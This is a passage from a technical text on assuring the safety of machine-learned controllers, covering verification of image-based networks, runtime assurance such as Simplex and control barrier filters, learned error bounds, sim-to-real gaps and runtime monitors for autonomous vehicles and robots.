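All 12 benchmarks also give the controller the machine's state directly, rather than through a camera or laser scanner. In the racing-car experiment by Ivanov and colleagues, the sensor model was the part that failed.

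### A finite model from sampled runs

If engineers have no reliable equations of motion, they can build a model from observed behaviour. In *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024) describe the system with a finite number of commands and labels (for the taxiing aircraft, the labels could be "left", "centre" and "right"). They start many runs from independently drawn states and cut the recordings into short overlapping windows, such as "centre, steer left, left". Each distinct window becomes a state of the finite model, and windows one step longer supply the transitions between states. Because the model is finite, a computer can examine all the behaviour it allows.

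The real system may do something that no recorded run showed. Coppola and colleagues bound this risk with the scenario approach. With a chosen confidence, the probability that a new run contains behaviour missing from the model is at most ε. The value of ε depends on the number of runs and on the size of the smallest subset of them that would have produced the same model. If five of 10,000 runs contain every window, the other 9,995 added nothing new, and ε is small. If thousands of runs each contributed a window of their own, many more windows probably remain unseen.

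If ε is 1 in 1,000 and every path through the finite model is safe, a new run is safe with a probability of at least 99.9%. This is no better than 3,000 safe test runs would show directly, but the model also lets engineers design a controller or check a new requirement without recording more runs.

The guarantee covers only runs as long as the sampled ones. Coppola and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which sampled single steps and chained them together, violated the assumptions behind its own bound, because after the first step the system's state is produced by the previous step rather than drawn at random. They extend the guarantee to longer runs only when engineers know something about the dynamics, such as a limit on how quickly neighbouring states can move apart. Their system is deterministic apart from its starting state, so gusts of wind would need separate treatment.

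### When the input is a camera image

For the ACAS Xu networks, the input set X is a box defined by limits on five numbers. For a network that takes camera images, X would have to contain every image the camera could record in a given situation. No formula describes all images of a taxiway from 1 metre left of its centreline, with wet concrete, tyre marks and the shadow of a passing aircraft.

Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from a camera image. A controller then steers the aircraft back to the centreline.

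One answer is to have a second network generate the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* introduced this design in 2021. The generator learns from example images to draw the view for a given position and heading. Two more inputs, which range from −0.8 to 0.8 according to Ladner and colleagues, represent everything else that can change in the scene. Engineers connect the generator to the controller to get a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A verifier can then bound the steering command for a range of positions. The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this kind, each of which was to determine whether the command stays close to a linear formula in one region. This kind of bound kept the taxiing example from growing.

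A related benchmark generates images of a vehicle ahead and checks whether a network's estimate of the vehicle's distance stays within a permitted range. The best tools settled 20 of 21 cases. They found a generated image for which the estimate left the range in 12 cases, and proved that it stays within the range in the other 8.

The proof also depends on the generator's training data, because it covers only the images that the generator can draw. If the training examples contained no wet concrete, the generator probably cannot draw any. The proof assumes that for every real image, some setting of the two extra inputs leads to nearly the same command. Engineers can test this assumption by searching for such a setting for each of a set of new camera images. If they succeed for 3,000 independent images, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the share of exceptions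 among images from the same source.

Researchers can also leave images out of the proof by replacing the camera and network with a table of error frequencies. They divide the aircraft's position into a few bins and count how often the network reports each bin when the aircraft is in a given one. The table, the controller and the aircraft's motion together form a Markov model, from which a computer can calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway.

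Every number in this design's table comes from the data. As with the earlier detectors, a model with independent successive errors can greatly underestimate the risk if one long shadow spoils several images in a row. The model also gives zero probability to any error that never appears in the data. If the network never confused left with right in 1,000 independent images, the true rate of that error could still be 0.3%. Engineers can use upper limits instead of measured frequencies, but they still need images with the right mix of light and weather.

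A perception contract starts from the other end. Engineers first work out how much error the controller can tolerate, and only then ask whether the network stays within it. If the network reports x + e instead of the true offset x, the taxiing aircraft moves to

x_next = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e.

The aircraft stays within 1 metre of the centreline whenever |e| ≤ 2 − |x|, where e is the network's error and x is the aircraft's offset from the centreline. The network may be wrong by up to 2 metres at the centreline, but by only 1 metre at the edge of the permitted strip. This proof needs no images and holds for any network that meets the contract, but engineers can check whether TaxiNet meets it only on the images they have. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes the same distinction, and describes such contracts as documents of assumptions and intended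 properties that are not guarantees by themselves. It also recommends that contracts state the sensor quality, delay and operating domain for which those properties are meant to hold.

Conformal prediction can supply the measured errors to compare with the contract. A single error limit for the whole taxiway would have to cover the worst region, so some researchers calibrate a separate limit for each range of states. Suppose the error is at most 0.4 metres when the aircraft is more than half a metre from the centreline, and at most 0.1 metres when it is closer. With the larger limit everywhere, the reachable range settles at ±0.4 metres. With both limits, the aircraft is within half a metre of the centreline after three steps, and the range settles at ±0.1 metres. Both ranges satisfy the contract, but the narrower one leaves more room for other errors.

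Each of these limits holds only with a stated probability, and a run uses them many times. If each limit may fail for 5% of images, the guarantee for a run of 20 images could be worthless, since the failure probabilities can add up to 100%. To keep the total at most 1 in 1,000, each limit may fail for at most 1 image in 20,000, which requires at least 19,999 calibration images in every region. Engineers can instead use one score per run, as in the earlier distance example. Both approaches are subject to the earlier conditions on calibration data.

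All of these designs depend on data, but they differ in how easy that dependence is to examine. The contract is the most useful for an assessor because it reduces the question about images to one inequality that anyone can test on new recordings. A generator is useful for finding failures because it makes it possible to search images nobody recorded. It provides weaker support for a safety claim because two extra inputs have to represent everything about the scene except the aircraft's position and heading.

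### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

Most verification methods treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the computer on board rounds after every operation. With 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

because the 1 disappears in the first sum. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the result is 1. The two calculations are mathematically identical, and a graphics processor may choose either order. A proof in exact arithmetic would confirm that a unit containing this sum always outputs 1, while the deployed unit outputs 0.

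Training is unlikely to produce such extreme weights by accident. In most networks, rounding changes the output only slightly and matters only when the output is very close to a limit. However, someone could build a network that behaves well when its operations run in one order and badly when they run in another. This makes the 2025 result by Szász and colleagues a practical concern for an integrator who buys a network from a supplier.

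The competition faces the same difficulty. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that satisfied the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample can overrule a proof only if it satisfies the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network using a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this run also rounds, so the answer in borderline cases still depends on the software.

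Engineers can allow for rounding error by proving a stricter property than they need. If the requirement is y ≤ 1.5 and rounding can change y by at most 0.001, a proof of y ≤ 1.499 is sufficient. They need a reliable limit on the rounding error for the actual processor. A few tools, such as PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, take rounding into account. Such a small margin does not cover the much larger changes caused by converting the network to 8-bit numbers.

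### What a robustness proof contributes to safety

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel of a particular image changes by more than a small amount. Critics object that such changes have little to do with the dangers on the road. A dark coat or a low sun changes many pixels by a lot, and the proof covers only small variations of images that engineers already have. The proof also doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a detector that misses a pedestrian in an image and in every slightly altered copy still counts as robust for that image.

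The published numbers support much of this criticism. One 2026 benchmark uses networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, specifically to make such proofs succeed. One network labels 83.5% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could also prove for only 66.0% of the test images that the label survives a change of 2/255 of the brightness range, less than 1%. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, or about 3%, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Another benchmark covers camera movements, but its example is a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre, the distance a car at 70 km/h travels in about half a microsecond.

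Bensalem and colleagues add that methods for proving local robustness can handle either only a few neurons or only a few changing inputs. The competition results weaken this claim, since the best tool settled 80% of the questions on CIFAR-100, where the networks have millions of parameters. Bensalem and colleagues also say that robustness can conflict with accuracy, which matches the loss of accuracy in the networks trained for larger changes.

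Defenders reply that one such proof is a lemma, a small result in a larger argument, and nobody should expect it to establish safety by itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* takes a similar view, that verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the system's requirements. The taxiing example has such a connection. The closed-loop proof works because the command stays within 0.05 of −0.5x for every offset in the range. A verifier can prove this bound, and without it the computed range grows to ±58 metres.

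A robustness proof supports a safety argument when its input set comes from the system. If a manufacturer specifies that a distance sensor is accurate to within 10 centimetres, a proof that no such error can change the command rules out one cause of failure. A radius of 2/255 around a photograph has no such basis unless it matches the measured noise of the camera. An assessor can ask which step of the safety argument would fail without the robustness proof. If the developers cannot name one, the proof may still be evidence of the network's quality, but it does not support the claim that the machine is safe.

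## Using control engineering to limit what the learned component can do

Engineers can often make a machine safe without proving anything about its learned controller. Between the controller and the motors, they place a simpler component that replaces any command that could lead to harm. The safety proof then concerns only the simpler component and the machine's physics, and it must hold for any command the learned controller sends.

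Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining. They also warn that the method should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

In their main example, a human takes the place of the learned controller. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS needed models of the aircraft and the terrain, but not of the pilot.

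### A trusted backup and a switch

The Simplex architecture has three parts: an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup controller that engineers trust, and a switch that chooses between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the two sets of states that the switch depends on. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety rule. It is recoverable if the backup can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. A car heading toward a wall at 100 mph from two feet away is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

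A car approaching a stationary obstacle is in a recoverable state if the gap is at least its stopping distance, which is 23.6 metres at 70 km/h with braking at 8 m/s². Suppose the car is travelling at that speed with a gap of 26 metres, the switch checks commands ten times a second, and the learned controller commands the car to hold its speed. After a tenth of a second the gap would be 24.1 metres, which is still recoverable, so the switch allows the command. Holding speed for another tenth would reduce the gap to 22.1 metres, so at the next check the switch brakes fully, and the car stops about 40 centimetres from the obstacle.

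To prove that this always works, engineers need to show that the machine starts in the recoverable set, that the backup keeps it there, and that the prediction covers everything that can happen before the next check, including delays in the computer and the brakes. Safety then follows step by step, because each accepted command leads to a state from which the backup still works. The proof depends on the assumed braking deceleration. On ice, braking at 2 m/s², the same car would hit the obstacle at about 60 km/h.

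The recoverable set is easy to calculate for a car on a straight road but hard for a machine with many state variables. Engineers can compute it in advance, but the result is usually smaller than the true set, so the switch intervenes earlier than necessary. Alternatively, the system can simulate the backup manoeuvre before accepting each command, but Hobbs and colleagues caution that a longer simulation is more sensitive to noise and model error. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that current switching methods face a trade-off between computing time and unnecessary intervention.

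*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation. In designs of this kind, the backup generates a sequence of commands meant to end in a safe state, and the switch stores the last sequence that passed the check. If a new sequence fails, the machine follows the stored one. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

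Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller may take over again. In the traditional design it never does, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version returns control to the network and retrains it on the commands that caused the intervention. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control once the system is safe and stable. If the switch returns control too readily, it may alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out actuators.

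The switch and the backup run on computers that can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If the computer running the switch crashes, the system loses that protection.

### Barrier functions and the margin for error

Simplex does nothing until the last moment and then replaces the command completely. A control barrier function allows smaller and earlier corrections. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. It would be enough in theory to forbid h from falling when it reaches zero, but a real machine needs time to slow down. The barrier condition therefore applies throughout the safe region:

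dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The constant α sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. When h is large it may fall fast, and at zero it may not fall at all. Multiplying by e^(αt) shows why the condition is sufficient:

d/dt (e^(αt) · h) = e^(αt) · (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0.

The product e^(αt) · h never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−αt). If h starts positive, it stays positive.

A safety filter takes each command from the learned controller and finds the closest command that satisfies this condition. For many machines the condition is linear in the command, so the computer only has to solve a small quadratic program. Engineers must also prove that, in every safe state, the motors and brakes can carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition, or the program may have no solution.

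The filter predicts dh/dt from a model. If the true value can be up to ε lower than predicted, the prediction has to satisfy the stricter condition dh/dt ≥ −αh + ε.

Suppose a car must stay 5 metres from an obstacle, so h is the gap minus 5 metres. Let α be 0.5 per second, and suppose the real closing speed differs from the commanded speed v by at most 0.5 m/s. The filter then requires

v ≤ αh − 0.5.

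At a gap of 25 metres, h is 20 and the permitted speed is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 = 9.5 m/s. If the learned controller requests 8 m/s, the request is unchanged, but a request for 12 m/s is reduced to 9.5 m/s. The limit falls as the car gets closer and, because of the margin, reaches zero at 6 metres instead of 5.

Now suppose the obstacle is a handcart rolling towards the car at 2 m/s. The real error is four times the assumed maximum, and if the car always drives at the permitted speed,

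dh/dt = −(0.5h − 0.5) − 2 = −0.5h − 1.5.

The solution, h(t) = 23e^(−0.5t) − 3, tends towards −3 instead of zero. After 3.5 seconds the gap is 6 metres and the permitted speed is zero. If the car cannot reverse, it stays there, and the cart comes within 5 metres half a second later and hits it after another 2.5 seconds. If the car can reverse, the filter makes it back away, and the gap settles at 2 metres.

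The distance lost is the excess error divided by α, here 1.5/0.5 = 3 metres. An assumed error of 2 m/s would have prevented the violation, but the permitted speed at 25 metres would then be 8 m/s, and the car would stop 9 metres short of every stationary obstacle.

This simple model also assumes that the car can follow the falling speed limit. With a stationary obstacle and no speed error, that takes a deceleration of 4.75 m/s² at the start. On ice, braking at 2 m/s², the car would stop only 2.4 metres from the obstacle. To cover ice, engineers have to include the braking distance in h.

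### Learning the error bound

The filter doesn't depend on the data that trained the controller, but engineers usually get the error bound from data too. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) say the usual approach is to split the machine's dynamics into a known model and an unknown remainder learned from measurements. They stress that any guarantee comes from the assumptions in the problem statement. The most important assumption is about states that nobody has measured.

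| Method | Assumption about unsampled states | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | The error changes by no more than L per unit of distance from a sample | L is too small, or the error jumps |
| Gaussian process | The error is as smooth as the chosen kernel implies | The real error varies more sharply than the kernel allows |
| Set-membership identification | The same formula and the same noise limit apply everywhere | The formula is wrong, or a disturbance exceeds the limit |
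| Physics-informed model | The built-in physical laws hold everywhere | The laws hold, but a learned quantity such as friction is wrong |

For example, suppose test drives show a speed error of 0.3 m/s at 10 m/s and 0.5 m/s at 20 m/s, and the engineers need upper limits on the error at 15 and 30 m/s. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.05, the error can grow by at most 0.05 m/s for each 1 m/s of difference in speed, so the limits are 0.55 m/s at 15 m/s and 1.0 m/s at 30 m/s. If the engineers instead estimate the constant from the two measurements, they get 0.02, and the limits fall to 0.4 and 0.7 m/s. The steepest slope between samples can never exceed the true maximum slope, so without an added margin the estimate is either exactly right or too low.

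Set-membership identification starts from a formula, such as error = θv plus a disturbance of at most 0.1 m/s. The first measurement restricts θ to between 0.02 and 0.04, and the second restricts it to between 0.02 and 0.03. The limits at 15 and 30 m/s are again 0.55 and 1.0, but they now depend on the formula and the disturbance limit. If a later measurement leaves no possible value of θ, at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. But a disturbance slightly above 0.1 m/s might exclude the true value of θ and still leave other values possible.

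*Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems* (Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2023) describes using a Gaussian process to learn the errors of a physical model. The process gives a predicted error and a band around it that widens with distance from the data. To turn the band into a guarantee, engineers typically assume a limit on a norm of the error function, which measures how large and irregular the function is. The guarantee also depends on the kernel, which sets how quickly the error can vary. With a standard kernel, a length scale of 10 m/s and one noiseless sample, the band 5 m/s away from the sample has 47% of its full width. Choosing a length scale of 20 m/s instead narrows it to 25% without any new data.

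Physics-informed models build physical laws into the learning. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, describe networks whose structure prevents the modelled machine from gaining more energy than its motors supply. The network learns an energy function H and two matrices, J and R, which describe how energy moves through the machine and how it dissipates. Its structure makes J antisymmetric and R equal to LLᵀ for some matrix L, so

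dH/dt = (power supplied) − |Lᵀ∇H|² ≤ (power supplied).

A model with a physical law built into its equations obeys that law in every state, whether or not the state was sampled. Adding only a training penalty for breaking the law encourages the model to obey it at the training points but does not guarantee that it will elsewhere. Even building in the law does not limit the model's prediction error to a known number of metres per second. A model can respect conservation of energy and still predict dry-road friction on ice, so engineers need another method to bound the remaining error.

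### Data that determine the parameters

A large dataset can leave the parameters of a model undetermined. Suppose the speed error at speed v is a + bv, and a car records it a thousand times while cruising at 20 m/s. The recordings show only that a + 20b = 0.5, which is true for a = 0.1 and b = 0.02, but also for a = 0.5 and b = 0. At 30 m/s, the first pair predicts an error of 0.7 m/s and the second predicts 0.5 m/s.

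Control engineers have a condition that rules this out, called persistent excitation. Let φ be the vector of known quantities that multiply the unknown parameters, here φ = (1, v). The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a constant c > 0 such that, in every window of T steps,

Σ φφᵀ ≥ c · I,

where I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that the data in every window carry information about every combination of parameters. At a constant 20 m/s, the sum is a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 20) and (20, 400). Its determinant is zero, so the condition fails. One measurement at 10 m/s and one at 20 m/s give the rows (2, 30) and (30, 500), with a determinant of 100, and the engineers can calculate both parameters.

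This condition is separate from representativeness. Data from a car that always cruises at 20 m/s represent its operation perfectly but do not determine a and b. A good controller makes the problem worse by keeping the machine close to one operating point, so engineers deliberately vary the speed or steering during data collection. The safety filter restricts this variation near the edge of the safe region, where an accurate error bound matters most.

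Persistent excitation lets engineers find the parameters of a formula, but it can't show that the formula is right. If the tyres begin to slip at 25 m/s, data from lower speeds won't reveal it, however varied those speeds are. Without sufficient excitation, a controller that adapts during operation can perform well with the wrong parameters. Brunke and colleagues note that adaptive control generally does not guarantee convergence to the true values and tends to fit the latest observations too closely.

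### Measuring how far a simulator is from the machine

Engineers can also measure the error of a whole simulator and design the controller to tolerate it. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames did this in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), using a four-legged robot and small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory. They sent each robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its next state with the prediction of a very simple model of motion.

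The largest difference in 600 recordings from the wheeled robots was 0.198, a figure that combines position and heading. The zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that a new difference from the same source has at least a 99.5% probability of staying within that limit. Another 1,800 recordings were consistent with this. For the four-legged robot, 100 recordings gave a corresponding probability of at least 97%.

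Akella and colleagues then added random errors of up to the measured size to every simulated step, and adjusted their controllers until the controllers succeeded in this harsher simulation. All 40 further runs with the real wheeled robots and all ten with the real four-legged robot succeeded. At 95% confidence, these runs rule out only failure rates above 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged robot.

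The 99.5% applies to a single step of a thirtieth of a second. It guarantees nothing about a run of 200 steps, just as the per-image error limits for the taxiing aircraft guaranteed nothing about a whole run. The simulated errors were also independent from step to step, while a real robot with a worn wheel drifts the same way every time. If the controller doesn't correct them, 200 independent errors typically add up to about 14 times the size of one, while 200 equal errors in the same direction add up to 200 times. Finally, the commands came from a uniform distribution, but the finished controller may favour commands for which the model is less accurate.

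Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, allowed the error to depend on the state and the command. They compared a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator, so their result includes no hardware measurements. They sampled states on a grid and used Lipschitz constants to extend the error bound to the states in between. Controllers designed without the error term failed in the simulator, where a pendulum left its permitted range and a wheeled robot hit an obstacle. Controllers designed with the error term succeeded, although the pendulum's controller could guarantee safety from fewer starting states.

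They describe the bound as having "100% correctness guarantees", but they estimated the Lipschitz constants from a finite number of samples, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates. A tight bound also requires a fine grid. Reducing the grid spacing to a fifth cut the largest error in the pendulum's angular speed from 0.20 to 0.056, but this takes 25 times as many points for the pendulum's two state variables and would take 125 times as many for the robot's three. To apply the bound to a physical robot, engineers would also have to add the difference between the simulator and the robot.

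### Filters around learned robot policies

More recent hardware tests measure how often a filtered robot fails rather than how far its model is from reality. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) adds a barrier filter to π0.5, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The robot had to complete tabletop tasks without disturbing a nearby object, such as a glass. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and the object with a sixth, and corrects any command that would bring the arm's ellipsoids towards the object's too quickly. The filter takes about 2 milliseconds per step on a laptop processor.

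| Result | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: object disturbed | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Simulation: robot touched the object | 53.85% | 13.17% |
| Simulation: task completed | 62.93% | 61.38% |
| Simulation: task completed, object undisturbed | 29.35% | 50.43% |
| Real arm: robot touched the object | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs |
| Real arm: task completed | 13 of 16 runs | 11 of 16 runs |

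The simulated figures are averages over six conditions, most of them with a moving object. Any displacement of more than a millimetre counts as a disturbance. The small fall in completed tasks was not statistically significant, though the true loss could still be more than three percentage points. In a separate test with stationary objects, a version of the filter raised the share of runs that were safe but unfinished from 1.50% to 21.94%. On the real arm, there were 3 contacts in 16 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 42%.

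A filter with a mathematical guarantee still allowed a disturbance in more than a quarter of the simulated runs. The guarantee assumes a stationary object, exact knowledge of its shape and position, and continuous correction. Agarwal acknowledges that the deployed system meets none of these conditions, so he treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result.

In one condition, where the object moved 300 millimetres away, he tested how much the results depended on perception. The filter reduced disturbances from 45.99% to 30.29% when it kept using the object's starting position, to 22.44% when it tracked the object with a camera, and to 18.43% when it had the object's exact shape and motion. Perception errors can't explain the disturbances that remained in the last case. They may occur because the filter approximates how the arm's joints move, leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected,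 and includes no term for the object's speed. Omitting the speed term also makes the filter fail in the handcart example.

Other filters show similar trade-offs. Agarwal also ran AEGIS, a 2025 filter that protects only the end of the arm. With it, the robot disturbed the object in 35.74% of runs and completed 62.55% of tasks. *VLPSA* (2026) reports that a whole-body filter reduced task success in one set of tasks but nearly doubled the rate of safe success. Some failures occurred when the learned policy didn't adapt and kept trying to pick up an object the filter stopped it from touching.

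### Where filters and backups fall short

A filter calculates h from an estimate of the machine's state, which often comes from learned perception. In the braking example, a detector that overestimates the gap by 3 metres makes the car stop 3 metres from a stationary obstacle instead of 6. If the detector misses the obstacle completely, the filter cannot calculate h for it. Much of the theory leaves out these perception errors, and Brunke and colleagues explicitly assume direct measurements of the state. Engineers can add a margin from conformal prediction, as long as the calibration data still match operating conditions.

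Average results can also hide mistakes about which object is dangerous. In six of Agarwal's 624 runs in the 300-millimetre condition, a language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object. The overall disturbance rate was still the same as with the correct name.

Some researchers train the filter to work directly from camera images. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter for robot navigation to imitate a barrier function that used information the robot's camera could not provide. This removes the separate state estimate, but the filter becomes a learned component that needs its own safety evidence.

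Other hazards are hard to express as a set of states. "Don't startle the pedestrian", for example, has no agreed boundary, unlike "keep 5 metres away", which is a condition on positions. Rules about order are easier because engineers can add a variable that records whether an earlier step has happened, though the robot must recognise that step correctly. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests learned filters for rules stated in ordinary language, including rules about order. In its collision-avoidance tasks, the image-based filters reduced collisions, but collision rates were still between 46% and 72%. In the ordering tasks, the robot followed the required order in 50% to 80% of trials.

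The backup can also be dangerous. Auto GCAS must not start its manoeuvre during in-flight refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is too slow to complete it. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a car, using full braking as the backup can cause a crash if a lorry is following closely, or leave the car standing on a level crossing.

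Agarwal's filter has no certified backup, so if no command satisfies all its constraints, the robot carries out the learned controller's original command. A system with several backups has to resolve conflicts between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. One design avoids the ground first, even if this means crossing the airspace boundary. A car that must choose between braking in front of a lorry and swerving towards a cyclist needs a similar order of priority, and can apply it only if its sensors have detected both.

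## Detecting in service that the assumptions have failed

A safety filter designed for dry asphalt can fail on ice without warning. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the safety argument's assumptions still hold. In a car with a braking system like SMIRK's, a monitor could compare the light, speed and road type with the ODD, and the camera image with the training images. It could also test a single assumption of a proof, such as that the brakes can slow the car by at least 8 m/s². A muddy lens on a clear rural road passes the first check but should fail the second. Black ice may pass both and fail only the third.

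Khan and colleagues found that uncertainty also arises during operation, and that runtime monitoring is one of the main remedies in the literature.

### Checking the operating domain

A speedometer or a rain sensor is enough to check some limits of the ODD. Combinations of conditions are harder to check, but the domain that Christensen and colleagues reconstruct from recordings can serve as a monitor for them, raising an alarm whenever a condition's affinity is below the threshold.

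The monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of valid conditions that engineers allow this threshold to exclude. At 10%, the monitor would raise an alarm for up to one in ten valid conditions. A rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 valid conditions that engineers did not use to build the domain.

The method merges near-identical recordings first, so a condition that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred a thousand times. The monitor can therefore detect a condition that is absent from the recordings, but not that a rare condition has become common. Christensen and colleagues left out neural detectors of unfamiliar inputs because these would need their own training, safety evidence and operational design domain (ODD).

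An operator can also enforce the domain from outside the vehicle. In April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water but only slowed down, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This protection does not require a car to judge the water's depth, but it depends on the weather information and the maps. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

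### Comparing an input with the training data

A classifier's confidence is a poor indicator of whether an input resembles its training data. Gu and Easwaran give the example of a model that predicts from two distance readings whether a robot is turning sharply to the right. The training samples covered only a small part of the possible readings, and the model's accuracy was almost 100% on those samples but 66% on test samples. Its confidence remained high even where it had no training samples.

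Their method measures the density of the training data instead. It adds imaginary points spread evenly over all possible inputs, then uses a decision tree to divide the inputs into boxes that separate real points from imaginary ones. In another of their examples, a network learns a sine curve from 40 samples between 0 and 5, none between 5 and 10, and 10 between 10 and 15. With 50 imaginary points, about 17 would fall in each interval, so real points would make up 71% of the points in the first interval, 0% in the second and 38% in the third. The network was most accurate in the first interval, less accurate in the third and by far the least accurate in the second. A system can reject inputs from boxes with a low share of real points and use its backup.

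Boxes suit a few sensor readings better than the many pixels of an image. For images, engineers can take the values z from one of the network's inner layers and measure their distance from the average μ of the training images:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where the matrix Σ describes how the values normally vary together. If a single inner value averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an image with a value of 6 has a distance of 4.

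This distance can reflect only the features that the network extracts. If a dark coat against a dark hedge produces almost the same inner values as the hedge alone, the image appears close to the training data and the detector misses the pedestrian. Conversely, the detector may recognise a pink lorry as an obstacle even if the lorry is unlike anything in the training data. Gu and Easwaran claim only that errors are more common on average where training data are sparse. An assessor should therefore ask how many of the component's actual errors a monitor catches, because a monitor can separate two datasets very well and still miss most errors.

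### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A proof about a closed loop usually needs several assumptions to hold at once. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin et al., 2021) notes that a single monitor for all of them is hard to build, so it divides the assumptions into parts that separate monitors can check, then combines the results.

For a car like the one in the corridor experiment, one monitor could check that the car started in the permitted strip, another that its laser readings fit the map, and a third that its wheels are not slipping. Each reports the probability cᵢ that its assumption holds. The monitors must be calibrated, which means that an assumption holds in about 90% of the cases where its monitor reports 90%. If the proof needs every assumption, then whatever the dependence between them,

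P(all hold) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − cᵢ).

For ten assumptions at 95% each, this lower limit is 50%. If the assumptions were independent, the probability that all ten hold would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Assuming independence therefore gives a higher figure, which may be wrong if one cause, such as heavy rain, affects several assumptions.

Assumptions can also be alternatives. If one proof covers a dry road at 70 km/h and another covers a wet road at 40 km/h, the assumptions of only one proof have to hold, so the combined confidence is at least the higher of the two individual confidences.

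Ruchkin and colleagues want the assumptions to be sufficient for the proof and relevant to safety. An assumption much stricter than safety requires causes alarms when the machine is in no danger. In their two case studies, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

The calibration comes from data, however, so a distribution shift can invalidate it together with the assumption it is meant to check.

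### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor detects 99% of unfamiliar images and raises a false alarm for 1% of familiar ones. If 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million images give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Familiar | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1%. At ten images a second, a false alarm occurs every ten seconds on average. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable, and a driver warned each time would soon ignore the warnings.

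For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Engineers can demonstrate this rate by testing 30,000 independent familiar images and getting no alarms. The 99% detection rate is harder to establish because it needs a representative sample of unfamiliar images, and engineers can only test the kinds they have thought of.

Requiring two monitors to agree would give 98 real alarms and 100 false ones if their errors were independent, but low sun could easily mislead both. Waiting for several alarms in a row has the same weakness, and at 70 km/h the vehicle travels almost ten metres in every half-second of waiting. Engineers can instead match the response to the alarm's reliability, for instance by saving a recording after a single alarm and reserving the backup action for stronger evidence.

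### The crash in Tempe

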